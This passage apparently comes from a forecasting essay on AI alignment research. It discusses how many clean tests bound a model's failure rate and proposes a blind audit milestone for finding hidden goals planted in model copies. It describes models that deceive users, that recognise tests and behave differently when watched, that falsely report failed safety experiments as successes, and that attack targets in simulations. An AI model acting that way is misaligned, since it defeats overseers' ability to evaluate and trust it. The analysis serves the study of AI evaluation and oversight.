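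The decision delayed one release, but OpenAI said it would use the same base model for later versions, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. A forecaster could reasonably conclude that alignment failures of this kind delay a company by weeks or months, as a failed acceptance test would delay an engineering project. But a later version could pass the company's test even if the company hasn't found the cause. If the same base model keeps producing deceptive versions, fixing each one is more like redoing work than making progress.

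### Whether AI will speed up this research

The most serious objection to pessimism about these dates is that AI may do much of the research. Many interpretability tasks suit AI agents, such as labelling thousands of neurons or running hundreds of small experiments, and evidence from 2026 suggests that agents can help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' agents investigated a misaligned model from start to finish. Cammarata describes experiments "at agentic scale" as part of a faster way to study networks, and reports that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

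AI can speed up safety research, but it also speeds up the development of the models that researchers are trying to understand. Suppose it takes 12 months to develop and check a new method, and a new model appears every four months. The method is three models behind when it is ready. If AI doubles the speed of both, the method takes six months and a new model appears every two, so the method is still three models behind. AI narrows this gap only if it speeds up safety research more than model development.

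AI may help less with this research at first, because so much of it depends on judgement. METR's staff did not find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although recent designs were better than those from a year earlier. A model that deceives its users could also report that a failed safety experiment had succeeded, and other researchers might build on the result for months and later have to redo their work.

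Safety work seems to have still been behind at the end of 2026. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's overall progress had roughly doubled during the preceding year. A pause could help both researchers and forecasters by giving methods more time to catch up with a model before the next one replaces it. But it would help less if the company kept training new models internally.

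### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose researchers do produce a model that passes every test. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Equivalently, n trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The next table applies this to a model that handles 10 million requests a day, an invented figure. The third column gives the trials needed if exactly one of them fails.

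| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 10 |

Making the standard ten times stricter requires ten times as many trials. This is manageable for short conversations that a program can score, but much harder for tasks that take an agent days or for behaviour that an expert has to judge.

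The trials also have to be independent and similar to real use. Thirty thousand versions of 300 basic situations provide much less evidence than 30,000 separate situations. The result applies only to the model tested, so the count of trials has to restart when the company trains a new one.

A model that recognises tests causes a bigger problem. Suppose it recognises 90% of the trials and behaves well in all of those, whatever it would do in real use. Only 3,000 of the 30,000 clean trials give evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the stakes are real, and 3,000 trials can only rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every trial, no number of trials is enough. Sonnet 4.5 shows how large the error could be. A model that misbehaved 8% of the time would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of passing 100 independent tests. By the formula, 100 clean tests would rule out a failure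 rate above 3%, and that calculation would be correct for a model that didn't know it was being tested.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Jackson reports that GPT-6 Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, yet it still attacked targets, including some it had said were real. A model might even behave worse in a test because it thinks nobody can be hurt. A model can therefore misbehave more or less often in tests than in use.

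Researchers can reduce this problem by making tests more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their text explanations more often mentioned being tested when the conversation was a test than when it was real, and did so less often after they rewrote the tests to look more natural. A tester could use these explanations to estimate which trials the model recognised as tests and exclude them. However, the explanations sometimes contain made-up claims, and nobody can directly observe what the model believed.

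### A milestone someone could forecast

"Solve alignment" and "understand the model" have no date because nobody has said what would count. The following invented milestone is much narrower, but two people who disagree about it could settle the matter:

*By 31 December 2027, an outside evaluator publishes a blind test of a leading company's model. Auditors using interpretability tools have found the hidden goal in at least 36 of 40 altered copies, and raised a false alarm on no more than 2 of 40 harmless copies. They have also found at least eight more goals than auditors without those tools.*

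The evaluator would need to publish these rules before the test begins:

- The model is the most capable one that the company offers to the public on 1 July 2027. This prevents the company from choosing an older model that its researchers already know well.
- The evaluator trains a different goal into each of the 40 altered copies, half of them by a method the auditors have never seen. The other 40 copies get a similar amount of harmless training. The auditors receive all 80 in random order and don't know which ones have hidden goals.
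- A second group of auditors gets the same copies, time and computing power, but can only send prompts and read the answers. Neither group sees the training data.
- The auditors write down each goal before they learn the answer. Judges who don't know which group wrote a description decide whether it is right.
- Each audit stops after one working day of human time and a fixed amount of work by AI agents. The test stops after all 80 copies, whatever the score, with no repeats or replacements. Audits that are unfinished on 31 December count as failures.

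If the auditors find 36 of 40 goals, the evaluator can be 95% confident that their true success rate on such goals is above 78%. With two false alarms in 40, the evaluator can be equally confident that the true false-alarm rate is below 15%. Smaller samples would take less work but provide little evidence, as the four teams in 2025 showed.

The rules also have to cover repeated attempts. A company with a 10% chance of passing by luck has a 27% chance of passing at least once in three tries. Every attempt should therefore use new copies, and the evaluator should publish the failures too.

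A forecaster should separate the chance that anyone runs this test from the chance of passing it, since a company may refuse for reasons unrelated to its tools. If the test is run, a 10% to 30% chance of passing at the end of 2026 seems reasonable. AI agents can already do audits of this kind, and they are improving quickly. But finding one planted objective is much easier than finding 36 of 40 in a new model, when half of the 40 were planted by an unfamiliar method. The evaluator could repeat the test on each new model to track progress toward a known total. The score would fall if earlier results no longer held for a new model.
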